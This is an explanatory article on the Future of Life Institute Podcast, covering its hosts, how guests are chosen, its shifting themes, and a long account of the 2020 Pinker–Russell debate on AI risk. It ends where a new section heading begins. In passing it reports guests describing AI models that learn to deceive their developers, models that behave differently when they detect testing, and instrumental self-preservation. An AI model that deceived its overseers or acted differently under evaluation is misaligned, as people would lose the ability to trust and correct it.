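# The Future of Life Institute Podcast: its guests, recurring themes and critics

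## What is the podcast, and who decides who appears on it?

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is a long-form interview show about technologies that could do great good or catastrophic harm, and AI is now its main subject. Its owner and producer is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The feed begins with a December 2015 interview with Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, and held about 270 episodes by June 2026. The main hosts have been Ariel Conn, Lucas Perry and, since 2022, Gus Docker.

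### The organisation behind the show

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark founded FLI with a few colleagues in 2014. Aguirre, who now runs it, told Filan (2025), the host of a podcast on AI safety research, that it began as a fairly academic body. In 2015 it funded what he called the first grants for technical AI safety research. It also held meetings, two of them in Puerto Rico, that brought academics together with people from industry and a few policymakers. Aguirre said that the heads of rival AI laboratories would sit in one room and agree with each other in those days, but that this no longer really happens.

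FLI then moved towards politics. It worked on the European Union's AI Act, testified before the US Congress, and in early 2023 published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Aguirre told Filan that FLI had taken positions before, such as opposing autonomous weapons, but that none had opposed the major companies' aims so directly. At the time of that interview, FLI still wanted a pause. It also wanted compulsory licences for the most advanced systems, and no superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) until developers can give very strong guarantees of safety. FLI continues to fund research and doctoral fellowships, and a small sister body, the Future of Life Foundation, sets up new organisations.

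Docker took over the podcast a few months before the pause letter, so nearly all of his episodes were made while FLI was campaigning openly. His predecessors worked for FLI when it was less outspoken.

Guests tend to assume that listeners know certain terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed most people would not count if civilisation later recovered. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. It is difficult partly because developers train a system to score well on something they can measure, and the system may learn to do so in ways that nobody wanted.

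Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its followers began with causes such as global poverty and animal suffering, and its donors have become large funders of work on AI risk. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, explains much of the shift toward AI. A project that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. If a thousand times as many people could live in the future, the figure would be 8 million. Many people who worry about AI never use this arithmetic, because they expect the danger within their own lifetimes.

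### What FLI says the show is

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the podcast on its main website as "Conversations with far-sighted thinkers", in which members of its team talk to researchers, policy experts, philosophers and other influential people. On the show's separate site, as of June 2026, FLI promised "nuanced discussions that balance scientific precision with accessible insights". FLI doesn't commit to airing opposing views in either description. It is open about owning the show, and on the show's *About* page it places the podcast within "a broader mission that includes grantmaking, education, and policy advocacy".

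The directory Play Podcasts listed 269 episodes of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast on 12 June 2026, about 310 hours of audio, with a median episode length of an hour and five minutes. FLI's own web archive listed fewer, 225 at one point in 2025, so any total is approximate. FLI advertises a weekly show but released only 15 episodes in the first 23 weeks of 2026. By the autumn it was keeping to the weekly schedule, and the episodes *Visualizing Moloch*, *Delisted* and *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us* came out exactly a week apart.

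Most episodes are single interviews, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also made three limited series. The *AI Alignment Podcast* ran to 29 episodes between 2018 and 2020 and approached the alignment problem from many disciplines. *Not Cool* was about climate change. FLI released its 27 episodes between September and November 2019, about two a week, and they made up about half of the 55 episodes released that year, the show's busiest. *Imagine A World*, eight episodes released in September and October 2023, was about what a good 2045 might look like, the year FLI had set for entrants to a 2022 worldbuilding contest. In March 2026 the feed also carried an unusual episode, a reading, nearly three hours long, of an essay on AI and cancer by Emilia Javorsky, who directs a programme at FLI.

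### The hosts

Conn oversaw media and outreach at FLI from 2015 to 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Ariel Conn* profile. In an interview that the institute published, she recalled taking a degree in English and working for a few years in advertising and marketing, then returning to university for physics and geophysics and studying earthquakes before settling on science communication. She gave her job title as director of communications and outreach and weapons policy advisor. The podcast's first host therefore also handled FLI's publicity and advised it on policy. Neither account of her career connects her with effective altruism.

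Perry studied philosophy at Boston College and then went straight into work on existential risk, according to Long Now Boston's speaker biography, *Lucas Perry*. At FLI he helped organise a 2017 conference on beneficial AI, worked on AI safety grants and a campaign for divestment from nuclear weapons, and spoke at universities and effective altruism (EA) events. Davey (2016), in *Effective Altruism and Existential Risks*, reported on two of those talks, at Duke University and Boston College. Perry told the students that work to reduce existential risks is "an essential part of being an effective altruist", and he wanted EA to spread among what he called the next generation of thought leaders. The *AI Alignment Podcast* began two years later, and Perry went on to host the main show.

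His last interview in the feed, dated 4 March 2022, was with Daniela and Dario Amodei about their new AI company, Anthropic. An episode list then shows a seven-month gap before interviews resumed on 6 October 2022, starting with several on nuclear weapons. Docker became host at about that time.

Docker has links to the movement too. According to his Future of Life Institute profile, he has been active in Effective Altruism Denmark and has a background in philosophy and computer science from the University of Copenhagen. He already had his own podcast, *Utilitarian*, which offered conversations "from a utilitarian perspective". Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Docker released the last of the podcast's 14 episodes on 11 March 2022, a week after Perry's final interview for FLI. It covered subjects close to EA's, including how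 best to reduce suffering, how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, and whether a world government would be a good idea.

Two of the three hosts thus came to podcasting through effective altruism. They probably knew EA's people and arguments better than those of its critics, but this is weak evidence about how either of them conducts an interview. On his old show, Docker gave the economist Bryan Caplan about nine minutes to set out his objections to utilitarianism, and more time on engineered pandemics and "Fanciful scenarios" (the label in the episode's chapter list).

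In August 2026 FLI still named Docker as the show's host and director, and it does not appear to have announced a successor since. The most recent guests include FLI's own heads. Tegmark appeared on *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control* on 13 November 2026, and Aguirre on *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever* on 2 December.

### How guests get on

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has no public policy on choosing guests. The closest thing to one appeared in an earlier description of the show on Apple Podcasts. In spring 2021, FLI wrote there that it interviewed researchers and thought leaders "who we believe will help spur discussion within our community", and that the interviews did not necessarily represent its views. By this loose criterion, guests had to interest people already in FLI's community, but they did not have to reflect the range of expert opinion as a group.

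By 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had replaced both sentences with a paragraph about its grants, its educational outreach and its advocacy at the United Nations and with the US government and European Union. FLI may have meant nothing by the change, since organisations often rewrite this sort of text. But new listeners no longer learn from the description that guests speak for themselves.

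From February 2021 until Perry's last episode, the show notes usually linked to a listener feedback survey. The link disappeared after the change of host, and FLI has not published the answers or said what it did with them. By contrast, 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity with a well-known podcast, runs a listener advisory group and says that listeners' responses help it decide whom to interview.

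Little is written down about how guests are chosen, so the episodes themselves are a better guide. The most revealing is one that FLI partly distanced itself from. In February 2021 Perry released an interview with John Prendergast, a psychologist and longtime meditator, about "non-dual awareness", the idea that the felt separation between oneself and the world is a habit of mind that people can see through. The episode is labeled "not an FLI Podcast" in the notes to Future of Life Institute's *John Prendergast on Non-dual Awareness and Wisdom for the 21st Century*. Perry opened by calling it a personal episode about a direction that excited him, and said that listeners who did not care for this kind of thing might want to skip it.

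He also gave a reason for releasing it to this audience. Perry argued that if engineers align AI with ordinary human values, they may amplify the blind spots that produce existential risks, so there is "a need to debug ourselves in order to debug AI". He allowed that technical and political work might be enough. This is a real, if unusual, argument about alignment, but an hour and three quarters of guided meditation and talk about the ego is far from FLI's normal work.

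Although the disclaimer said this was not an FLI podcast, the interview went out in the same feed as everything else, between an episode with a campaigner against nuclear weapons and a discussion of drone swarms. FLI gave it a page on its website with a full transcript, and the Future of Life Institute notes to the episode closed with the usual appeal for donations to FLI. Perry evidently had room to follow his own interests, though he or a colleague thought the result strayed far enough to need a label. He kept following those interests after leaving FLI, and by February 2023 he was discussing stages of awakening with the spiritual teacher Rupert Spira on his new show, *The Mu Podcast* (Spira, 2023, *Episode 57*). The case is nearly six years old, though, and concerns a former host, so Docker may have more freedom or less.

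Senior staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also ask the questions in some episodes. In January 2023 Javorsky stood in as interviewer for two episodes with Sean Ekins, a scientist who had found that drug-discovery software could be repurposed to design the nerve agent VX. FLI's notes present both as special episodes. In 2024 Tegmark took part in an interview with Christian Nunes of the National Organization for Women about deepfakes, which FLI was then campaigning on. When senior staff take part, FLI as an organisation, and not only the host, probably helped book the guest.

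Other guests appear through cross-posts, which are episodes that another show made and FLI republishes in its own feed. FLI has drawn on *The Cognitive Revolution*, an AI podcast hosted by Nathan Labenz. In February 2026 it reran his conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and credited the original in the notes. An earlier special in the FLI feed has Labenz talking to Flo Crivello about AI as a new form of life. In these cases FLI decides only whether to run the episode, since Labenz has already picked the guest and decided how hard to press them.

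At least one listener thinks the new host has changed who appears on the show. In a May 2024 review on Apple's page for the podcast, a self-described long-time admirer complained that "since the change of hosts" it had been giving a platform to "fear mongering LessWrong nerds", a reference to the online forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. The reviewer wanted more evidence and less conjecture, and singled out the two most recent guests. This is one person's opinion, and it makes the earlier years sound more different than they were, since Perry made 29 episodes on AI alignment alone. The reviewer reasonably assumes that the host picks the guests, as Docker is also the show's director, but FLI has not said whether its leadership proposes guests or can turn them down.

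## Who has been invited, and what do they talk about?

The Apple reviewer who complained about the new host was right that the guest list had changed. In 2021, Perry's last full year, about six of 17 episodes were mainly about AI, judging by their titles and show notes. In Docker's first seven months, the share was roughly two thirds. Each of 24 episodes released between February and early December 2026 concerns AI.

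The kind of guest also changed. Perry interviewed several researchers who worked at the big AI laboratories, while many of Docker's recent guests want to restrain or stop those laboratories.

### The first seven years

Between 2015 and 2019, Conn interviewed people who worked on several kinds of catastrophic risk. She spoke to Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests fail. She also spoke to Beatrice Fihn, who ran the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Her guests also included AI researchers such as Ian Goodfellow and Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic some years later.

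Some of these conversations were mostly about history. In *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain*, Conn and Tegmark talked to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Russia, the spraying of herbicides in Vietnam and a disputed chemical attack. They did not discuss AI. Conn's climate series was also unrelated to AI. Its last guests included Naomi Oreskes, on why people should trust scientists, and two Cambridge researchers, on how bank customers can put pressure on fossil fuel companies.

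Perry overlapped with Conn from 2018 and brought in alignment researchers and philosophers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell discussed how a machine might infer what people want from what they do. Jan Leike, who led a team at DeepMind, explained recursive reward modelling in December 2019. In this method, developers train one model to predict which behaviour people would approve of, then use its predictions to train another. When a task is too hard for people to judge alone, AI assistants trained in the same way help them evaluate it.

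The podcast's guests have also included the philosophers Peter Singer, Iason Gabriel and Peter Railton. Gabriel, also at DeepMind, discussed how to choose values for an AI system when people disagree about morality. Railton, according to the Future of Life Institute's notes, considered whether machines could learn morality from experience, as children do. These two conversations came within about two weeks of each other in 2020, and each ran for more than an hour and a half.

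Perry also recorded many episodes on subjects other than AI safety. In 2020 and 2021 he interviewed a secular Buddhist teacher, a trainer in nonviolent communication, and the astronomer Avi Loeb. He interviewed Loeb twice on one day, about whether an interstellar object and some UFOs might be alien technology.

### Docker's guests

The opening interviews on nuclear weapons were followed by three episodes with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She discussed when AI might become "transformative", which roughly means changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her best-known method, biological anchors, uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power such a system would need. She then described how a model trained with naive safety measures might learn to deceive its developers, and in the third episode she discussed how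 she could be wrong.

Neel Nanda followed in February 2023 with three episodes, mostly on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a neural network. Lennart Heim explained why governments might regulate AI through computing power. The most advanced systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, and officials can count chips more easily than they can track data or ideas. He also discussed what might go wrong with this approach. Later that year Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described how AI could cause a catastrophe.

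Between 6 October 2022 and 27 April 2023, the Future of Life Institute released 30 episodes with only 14 guests. Docker was splitting interviews into parts and releasing one a week, and several parts end with a short segment called "The next episode". Counting appearances from this period therefore overstates the number of guests.

The clearest example is Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, an AI safety company. He has been on the show seven times, more than any other guest from outside FLI. Three of his episodes came out in consecutive weeks in January and February 2023, and two more in April, when he talked about GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. These five were probably recorded in two sittings. He returned once in 2024 and once in November 2026, so he has had about four separate conversations with Docker.

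Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has appeared at least five times, at intervals since 2018. He has probably been interviewed more often than Leahy. In March 2021 he told Perry about his results on the limits of AI safety, including the argument that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program is friendly. Rohin Shah has appeared in four episodes, including both parts of a 2019 overview of alignment research.

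The outsiders whom FLI has invited back most often lean towards alarm. Shah is fairly moderate about the danger, but Leahy and Yampolskiy are two of the most pessimistic people in the field.

### From lab leaders to lab critics

Daniela and Dario Amodei seem to have been the last heads of a leading AI company to appear on the podcast, in March 2022. Anthropic, their company, was about a year old and had published some research but was not yet selling a chatbot to the public. Perry interviewed them for two hours, asking why they had founded the company, why safety researchers should build large models at all, and how their work fitted with a race towards more powerful AI. They spent about seven minutes on racing and about nine on jobs and working life at Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute linked to the company's careers page in the episode notes.

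In 2025 Docker's guests included Steven Adler and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI and become worried critics of the AI race, and Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies. In October 2026 the journalist Garrison Lovely appeared on the episode *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us*, and a month later Tegmark discussed state lawsuits against technology firms.

I should not be read as a change from friendly to hostile overnight, though.

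The change was gradual, and criticism of the industry goes back to Perry's time. In November 2020 he interviewed Mohamed Abdalla, a doctoral student who, according to the Future of Life Institute's notes, compared big technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's methods. Company heads were rare guests before 2022, and Perry had more success booking working researchers. Leike and Gabriel were at DeepMind when he spoke to them, and Shah had joined it by the time of his November 2021 episode.

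FLI has not said whether it stopped inviting company leaders or they stopped accepting, though either would make sense after the 2023 pause letter. Either way, listeners hear about the companies' plans mainly from people who have left or never worked there. Former employees can describe how a laboratory makes decisions, but they can't be held accountable for what it is doing now.

### Older dangers in a new form

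The show still covers nuclear war, biological weapons and military technology, but guests now discuss them mostly in connection with AI. Fihn's appearances show the change. In January 2021 she and Perry talked for over an hour about deterrence, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. She came back in September 2026 to discuss what a US-China deal on AI might look like. Docker presumably wanted her experience of campaigning for a treaty.

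In late 2022, Vincent Boulanin, a specialist in military technology, discussed the dangers of putting AI into nuclear weapons systems over two episodes.

The podcast's discussions of biology also shifted towards AI. In October 2021, Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, talked to Perry about dangerous pathogens escaping from laboratories and research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In the August 2026 episode *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity*, Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience began with AI, which he said could speed up work on vaccines and diagnostics but also make misuse easier for people with less training. He discussed having companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. He also covered mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary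 biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

Fady's was one of only a few episodes that summer. In July, David Manheim had appeared on the episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. He talked about developers who train their models to do well on particular tests, and about models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Autonomous weapons have always been an AI subject, but the questions have become more urgent. In March 2020, Perry and Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, spent about 13 minutes on where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses. They then distinguished between weapons that need a person's approval for each strike, weapons that a person only supervises, and weapons that act alone. A year later, Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn considered a ban on small weapons designed to kill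 people. In September 2026, Docker asked the journalist Katrina Manson whether people can still control AI-assisted "kill chains", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

The podcast now rarely covers climate change. It ran a series on the subject in 2019, and Perry returned to it in 2020 and 2021, but none of the 24 episodes from 2026 is about it. FLI's description of itself in podcast directories still names climate change as one of its four main risks, but its own website now lists only AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons.

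### Alignment and the race

In July 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained to Perry that alignment can fail in two ways. Developers may choose a training objective that leaves out something people care about, which is a failure of outer alignment. Or they may choose a good objective but end up with a model that pursues something else, which is a failure of inner alignment.

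Hubinger then assessed three proposals for building advanced AI safely:

- In imitative amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of that same model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges.
- In microscope AI, people study what a model has learned and use the knowledge themselves, without letting the model act.

He also asked whether each could compete with less safe methods on cost and performance, since a safe design doesn't protect anyone if nobody uses it, as the Future of Life Institute's notes on "training competitiveness" suggest.

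MIRI's president, Nate Soares, came on in 2025 to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the episode, *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, he argued that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, using a training process that adjusts billions of numbers to produce behaviour that nobody writes by hand or fully understands. Engineers normally learn by fixing what fails, but Soares thinks this will not work with superintelligence because people would not survive the first serious failure. He concluded that countries should agree to ban research towards it.

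Hubinger was comparing ways to build advanced AI, while Soares wanted nobody to build it. Docker did not cause all of this change, since MIRI had itself moved from technical research to campaigning and AI had become far more capable. The show still covers technical alignment work. Ryan Kidd's February 2026 episode, for example, was partly about whether AI systems could do alignment research. But calls for a ban are now common. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group Control AI, argued for one in Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* (2026), and Leahy discussed a legal ban in November.

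The race between AI developers has been a theme throughout. In February 2020 Perry and two policy specialists spent about 17 minutes on why racing is bad and whether it is rational. They still had to explain why people worried about far more advanced AI should care about current policy. In March 2023 the former poker champion Liv Boeree talked about "Moloch", a name for competition that pushes everyone into doing what none of them wants. Her first examples were beauty filters and scientists chasing citations, and she turned to AI in the last ten minutes. Docker discussed Moloch again in September 2026 with the filmmaker Tom Cozens, in an episode entirely about the AI race.

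### Minds, money and hope

The podcast now discusses moral philosophy less often, though questions about consciousness have returned in a more political form. In January 2022 David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, talked to Perry about whether computers could be conscious and what people would owe to simulated beings. A year later Tobias Baumann worried that artificial minds might suffer in enormous numbers.

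When Aguirre took up the subject in December 2026, he was mainly worried about the risk to people. He warned that granting AI systems legal rights could quickly erode human control, because they can be copied, while a person has only one body and one vote. He calls this the "rights monster." According to the Future of Life Institute's notes, he also discussed companies run by AI and proposed that developers avoid making systems whose moral status is unclear. That proposal would also address Baumann's concern about suffering, since it would keep developers from creating systems that might suffer.

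Worries about concentrated power have grown out of an older discussion about money. In February 2020 Cullen O'Keefe explained the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large. Perry spent about 13 minutes on objections. The plan assumes that the companies would remain subject to the law and keep their promise. Later guests have been less sure that ordinary people would keep enough power to enforce such a promise. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in jobs and institutions, without any sudden takeover.

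The podcast spends less time on hopeful futures than it used to. In June 2020 Perry released an episode with the philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, and a Berlin music producer whose album Pearce's writing had inspired. Perry also covered how people eradicated smallpox and saved the ozone layer. In December 2022 Anders Sandberg talked at length about how large and rich a future civilisation could be. The hopes in 2026 are more modest. Javorsky argued that AI can help with cancer, but that poor data, bad incentives and the complexity of biology hold research back more than a lack of intelligence does. Leahy's latest interview ends with about seven minutes on diplomacy and optimism.

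### Attachment to chatbots

The newest theme is how chatbots affect their users, to which Docker devoted five full episodes in 2026. He had touched on it in February 2023, when he asked Nanda, in a quick round of 21 questions, whether relationships between people and AI are morally acceptable. They discussed it for a little over a minute.

Zak Stein, who studies education, argued that humanlike AI can exploit the system in the brain that bonds children to their parents. Claire Boine discussed gaps in European and American law and the business side, including companion apps that are free at first and charge for more. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Michael Toscano wanted governments to hold technology companies accountable to families, and talked about sexualised chatbots, self-harm and phones in schools.

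In October, Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who has written about people and computers for decades, discussed what she calls artificial intimacy. She argued that real intimacy requires vulnerability and that people need solitude and even boredom. Five days later, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, talked about flattering AI companions, emotional manipulation and users who develop delusions.

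These harms do not depend on superintelligence, and people can study them now. A listener who finds talk of extinction far-fetched could still take them seriously.

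## How have sceptics been treated?

The best-known sceptic to appear on the podcast is Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had dismissed fears of AI in his book *Enlightenment Now*. In June 2020 Perry gave him a long and courteous hearing, but alongside an opponent, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard AI textbook and had recently published *Human Compatible*, about how people might lose control of AI. Most dissenting guests since then have disputed only part of the case for worrying about AI.

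### Pinker and Russell

Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell agreed for much of the first 70 minutes, according to the transcript of Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits...* (2020). Both thought that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge numbers of examples, would stall unless researchers combined it with older methods of reasoning. They also agreed that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Pinker took this to mean that an intelligent machine need not seek power, while Russell worried that it need not share people's goals either.

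They spent the last 42 minutes on existential risk. Pinker began with superintelligence, and said that in many discussions you could replace the word with "magic" and the sentence would read the same. He doubted that squirrels, octopuses and people sit on one scale that continues upwards.

Russell accepted that there was no single scale of intelligence. Chimpanzees can beat people at remembering digits, he said, but nobody would choose to be the chimpanzee. He then described how researchers might progress from programs that win at Go to systems that act in the real world. A Go program sees the whole board, knows all the rules and chooses among a few hundred moves. Researchers could relax these conditions one by one, and if performance stayed superhuman, they would have a system that could outplan generals and chief executives. Russell said this was conceivable but did not go as far as calling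 it plausible.

Pinker showed that the concept was vague, which doesn't make the thing impossible. His more technical objection, that a system would need training on 60 million other diseases and their cures to cure cancer, now looks weak. In April 2026 Docker and Carina Prunkl, a researcher at the French institute Inria, discussed why AI systems can solve hard coding and maths problems yet still fail at simple tasks, according to the Future of Life Institute notes. Such uneven abilities support Pinker's doubts about a single scale, but developers did not need millions of solved research problems of each kind to get this far.

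Pinker next said that stories in which AI wants to dominate people are based on confusing intelligence with dominance. The two go together in humans, he said, because we evolved by competing. He also disputed the argument that any system with a goal must protect itself because it can't achieve anything once it is switched off. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings.

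Russell said no serious thinker in the field believed in a will to dominate. He pointed instead to an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a powerful optimiser will try to gain computing power and other resources because they help with whatever goals it has. Pinker's examples show that not every complex system must preserve itself, but they do not refute Omohundro's argument. A phone makes no plans, and the bee's death serves the colony. A system that could plan would have a reason to protect itself whenever its survival served its goal.

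They argued longest about badly chosen goals. Pinker mocked scenarios in which an AI system told to make paperclips turns people into paperclips, or one told to cure cancer gives everyone tumours to experiment on. Even a car is designed with more than one goal, he said, which is why it has brakes and a catalytic converter. He thought no engineer would give a machine one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first. He also thought a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be stupid, and so not superintelligent.

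Russell had used the cancer example in his own book, but he said that adding goals would not remove the problem. A system with many goals still has to combine them into one ranking of possible futures. Its designers might award points for a thousand things they care about but forget the colour of the sky. The system would then have no reason not to turn the sky orange with pink stripes if that gained it even a few points elsewhere. Russell said that optimisers typically push such forgotten features to extremes, and that nobody can list everything that matters to people.

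Pinker replied that the scare stories all involve a single goal, which is true but doesn't answer Russell's argument. He came closer to answering it near the end, when he contrasted machines that optimise a ranking of futures by any means with "tools that solve specific problems". Russell's argument is much weaker if developers build only such tools, as Pinker seemed to assume they would. The Future of Life Institute doesn't assume this, and in 2026 Aguirre argued on the podcast for purpose-built tools under human control, in the episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

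Pinker also trusted engineers to test their work. He quoted Russell's remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Russell replied that billions of test calculations had missed an arithmetic fault in Intel's Pentium chip. He said a superhuman system would be much harder to test, because engineers would have to simulate all the ways it might use the world to reach its objective.

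In his closing statement, Russell recounted a conversation with Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook. LeCun had told him that a company would have to be extremely stupid to put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about click-through, which means choosing content by how likely people are to click on it, LeCun said that Facebook had dropped it years earlier because it was the wrong objective. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that competent companies don't make such mistakes. But by LeCun's account, Facebook had noticed the mistake and corrected it, much as Pinker would expect. Pinker had no chance to say so because Perry then ended the discussion.

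### Killer gerbils and nuclear power

Pinker also objected to multiplying a tiny probability of extinction by an enormous number of future lives. He said this could justify spending on any danger people can imagine, even "toxic killer gerbils". Russell asked whether Pinker would dismiss the gerbils if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them.

Pinker's objection works against anyone who relies only on the size of the harm. Russell did not, so he needed a reason to think the danger was likely enough to deserve attention. Yet he did not think it "particularly plausible that we will be destroyed by superintelligent AI". He said people would probably get early warnings and would then restrict the technology or work out how to make it safe. He thought the danger was still worth worrying about because people could not do this without first discussing how things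 might go wrong.

Pinker and Russell drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Pinker said exaggerated fear had deprived countries of an energy source that would help with climate change. Russell said the industry had paid too little attention to its risks, and that after Chernobyl people lost the benefits as well. Pinker also feared that clever people would spend their time on AI when they were needed more on climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. His concern about priorities was reasonable, but neither man said how much money or talent was going to AI safety in 2020, so listeners could not judge whether it was too much.

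Late in the discussion, Pinker used one of Russell's arguments against him. He said that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee every failure, it is also too complicated for a machine to foresee how people will react. The machine would have to learn by experiment, at whatever speed the physical world allows. This was probably his best point. It counts against stories in which AI outwits everyone without making a mistake, and Russell agreed that some predictions in the field were physically impossible.

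A flawed machine could still do great harm. Russell borrowed a comparison from the inventor Danny Hillis, who likens the fossil fuel industry to an AI system that pursues a badly designed objective and has outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker had a simpler explanation: people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. That explanation doesn't require superintelligence, so the comparison supports Russell's argument less than he wanted.

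### How Perry handled it

Perry asked Pinker whether people would build superintelligence and whether it would threaten humanity, invited Russell to respond, and then said nothing until he asked for closing statements. He didn't say which of them he agreed with. Pinker set out his whole case without interruption, but in this part of the episode Russell spoke last and said about three-fifths of the words.

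Perry intervened little, which let both guests leave difficult questions unanswered. He could have asked Pinker again about systems with many goals, and asked Russell why an outcome he considered unlikely deserved so much of the field's attention. Shortly before the debate, Perry himself had said that humanity's problems "simply require intelligence to solve them". Pinker then criticised people who assume, without explaining what a solution would look like, that a superintelligent system could end a war in the Middle East.

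Perry also left out Russell's ties to FLI when he introduced him, though he listed Russell's work for the World Economic Forum and the United Nations. Russell sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and had received one of its first research grants. He had also helped FLI make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of tiny drones that hunt people down, and he mentioned the film during the episode without saying that he had worked on it. A listener might reasonably have taken him for an independent expert.

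FLI did not hide the disagreement, though. Kumar (2020), in *FLI June, 2020 Newsletter*, put the episode at the top.

The episode drew little response on AI risk forums. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists no separate post about it in the days after its release. Shah, a repeat guest on the podcast, reviewed the episode in his Alignment Newsletter and sided with Russell. He was frustrated that Pinker did not respond to the point about multiple goals, but acknowledged that Pinker and Russell might have dropped the subject by accident.

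One reader of the newsletter accused Pinker of sleight of hand. People who explain AI risk often show how each of several proposed goals could go wrong, and the reader said Pinker treated these teaching examples as predictions. Another reader asked whether the interview predated GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had just released, and thought it could already do, in a rudimentary way, some of what Pinker and Russell said AI lacked. On the EA Forum, a commenter on *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* wrote that Pinker had "drastically misrepresented" Russell in his book. These comments all came from places where most readers already took AI risk seriously, so they are weak evidence of how the debate sounded to anyone else.

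Pinker remained critical afterwards. In March 2023 he accused people who worry about AI of piling one dubious assumption on another, and called their discussions "unmoored" from psychology, history and "real AI". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the passage, and the blogger found him harsh but largely agreed.

### Guests who disagree in part

The economist Robin Hanson, who has long doubted that one AI system will suddenly leap far ahead of the rest, has appeared under two hosts, in 2016 and 2022. In November 2022 he and Docker spent about seven minutes on when people should start worrying about AI safety and about five on whether the current AI boom differed from earlier ones, according to the chapter list in the Future of Life Institute notes. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days later. The week before, Docker had given Hanson slightly longer to discuss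 his theory about when humanity will meet aliens.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and industry, appeared on the podcast in 2023. He accepts that AI carries risks but thinks progress can deliver safety, so he disagrees with guests who want to stop AI development. Ben Goertzel, a 2025 guest, has spent decades trying to build AI with human-level abilities and still wants people to build it. He disagrees with FLI about that aim, which puts him further from its position than Crawford.

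Samuel Hammond, an economist who appeared in 2023 and 2024, is harder to classify. In the second interview, he and Docker spent about eight minutes on what the Future of Life Institute's notes call "Superintelligence as an ideological goal", and another seven comparing superintelligence with general progress. If developers are pursuing superintelligence out of ideology, they could choose to build something else. That is a challenge to the companies at least as much as to people who fear them, and an FLI campaigner could readily agree with it.

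Sceptics have disagreed with FLI more directly about autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre had argued in print that the scenario in *Slaughterbots* was unrealistic, but Perry still interviewed him for a full episode in 2020. Pinker also questioned the campaign against these weapons, arguing that people should compare them with the artillery and bombing that have already killed millions. Russell saw "some truth in that", but objected to the weapons because a few people could launch a million drones, whereas a million rifles need a million soldiers.

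Docker doesn't seem to have staged a debate like the one between Pinker and Russell. The Future of Life Institute's podcast site credits him with "thoughtful curiosity", which suggests he draws guests out more than he argues with them. But he does put objections to guests who are worried about AI. In January 2023 he spent about 11 minutes with Leahy on whether predicting human-level AI soon means betting against the market, and on how far to trust prediction markets. If investors expected an economic upheaval within a few years, share prices and interest rates ought to reflect it, and Leahy had to explain why the market might be wrong.

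Docker did something similar with Alan Robock, who studies nuclear winter. They spent seven minutes of a 41-minute interview on scepticism about Robock's theory. The chapter lists show that Docker raises objections and gives guests time to answer them. It is harder to tell how often he follows up on a weak answer. Perry never did so in the second half of the Pinker episode.

### When opponents present the objections

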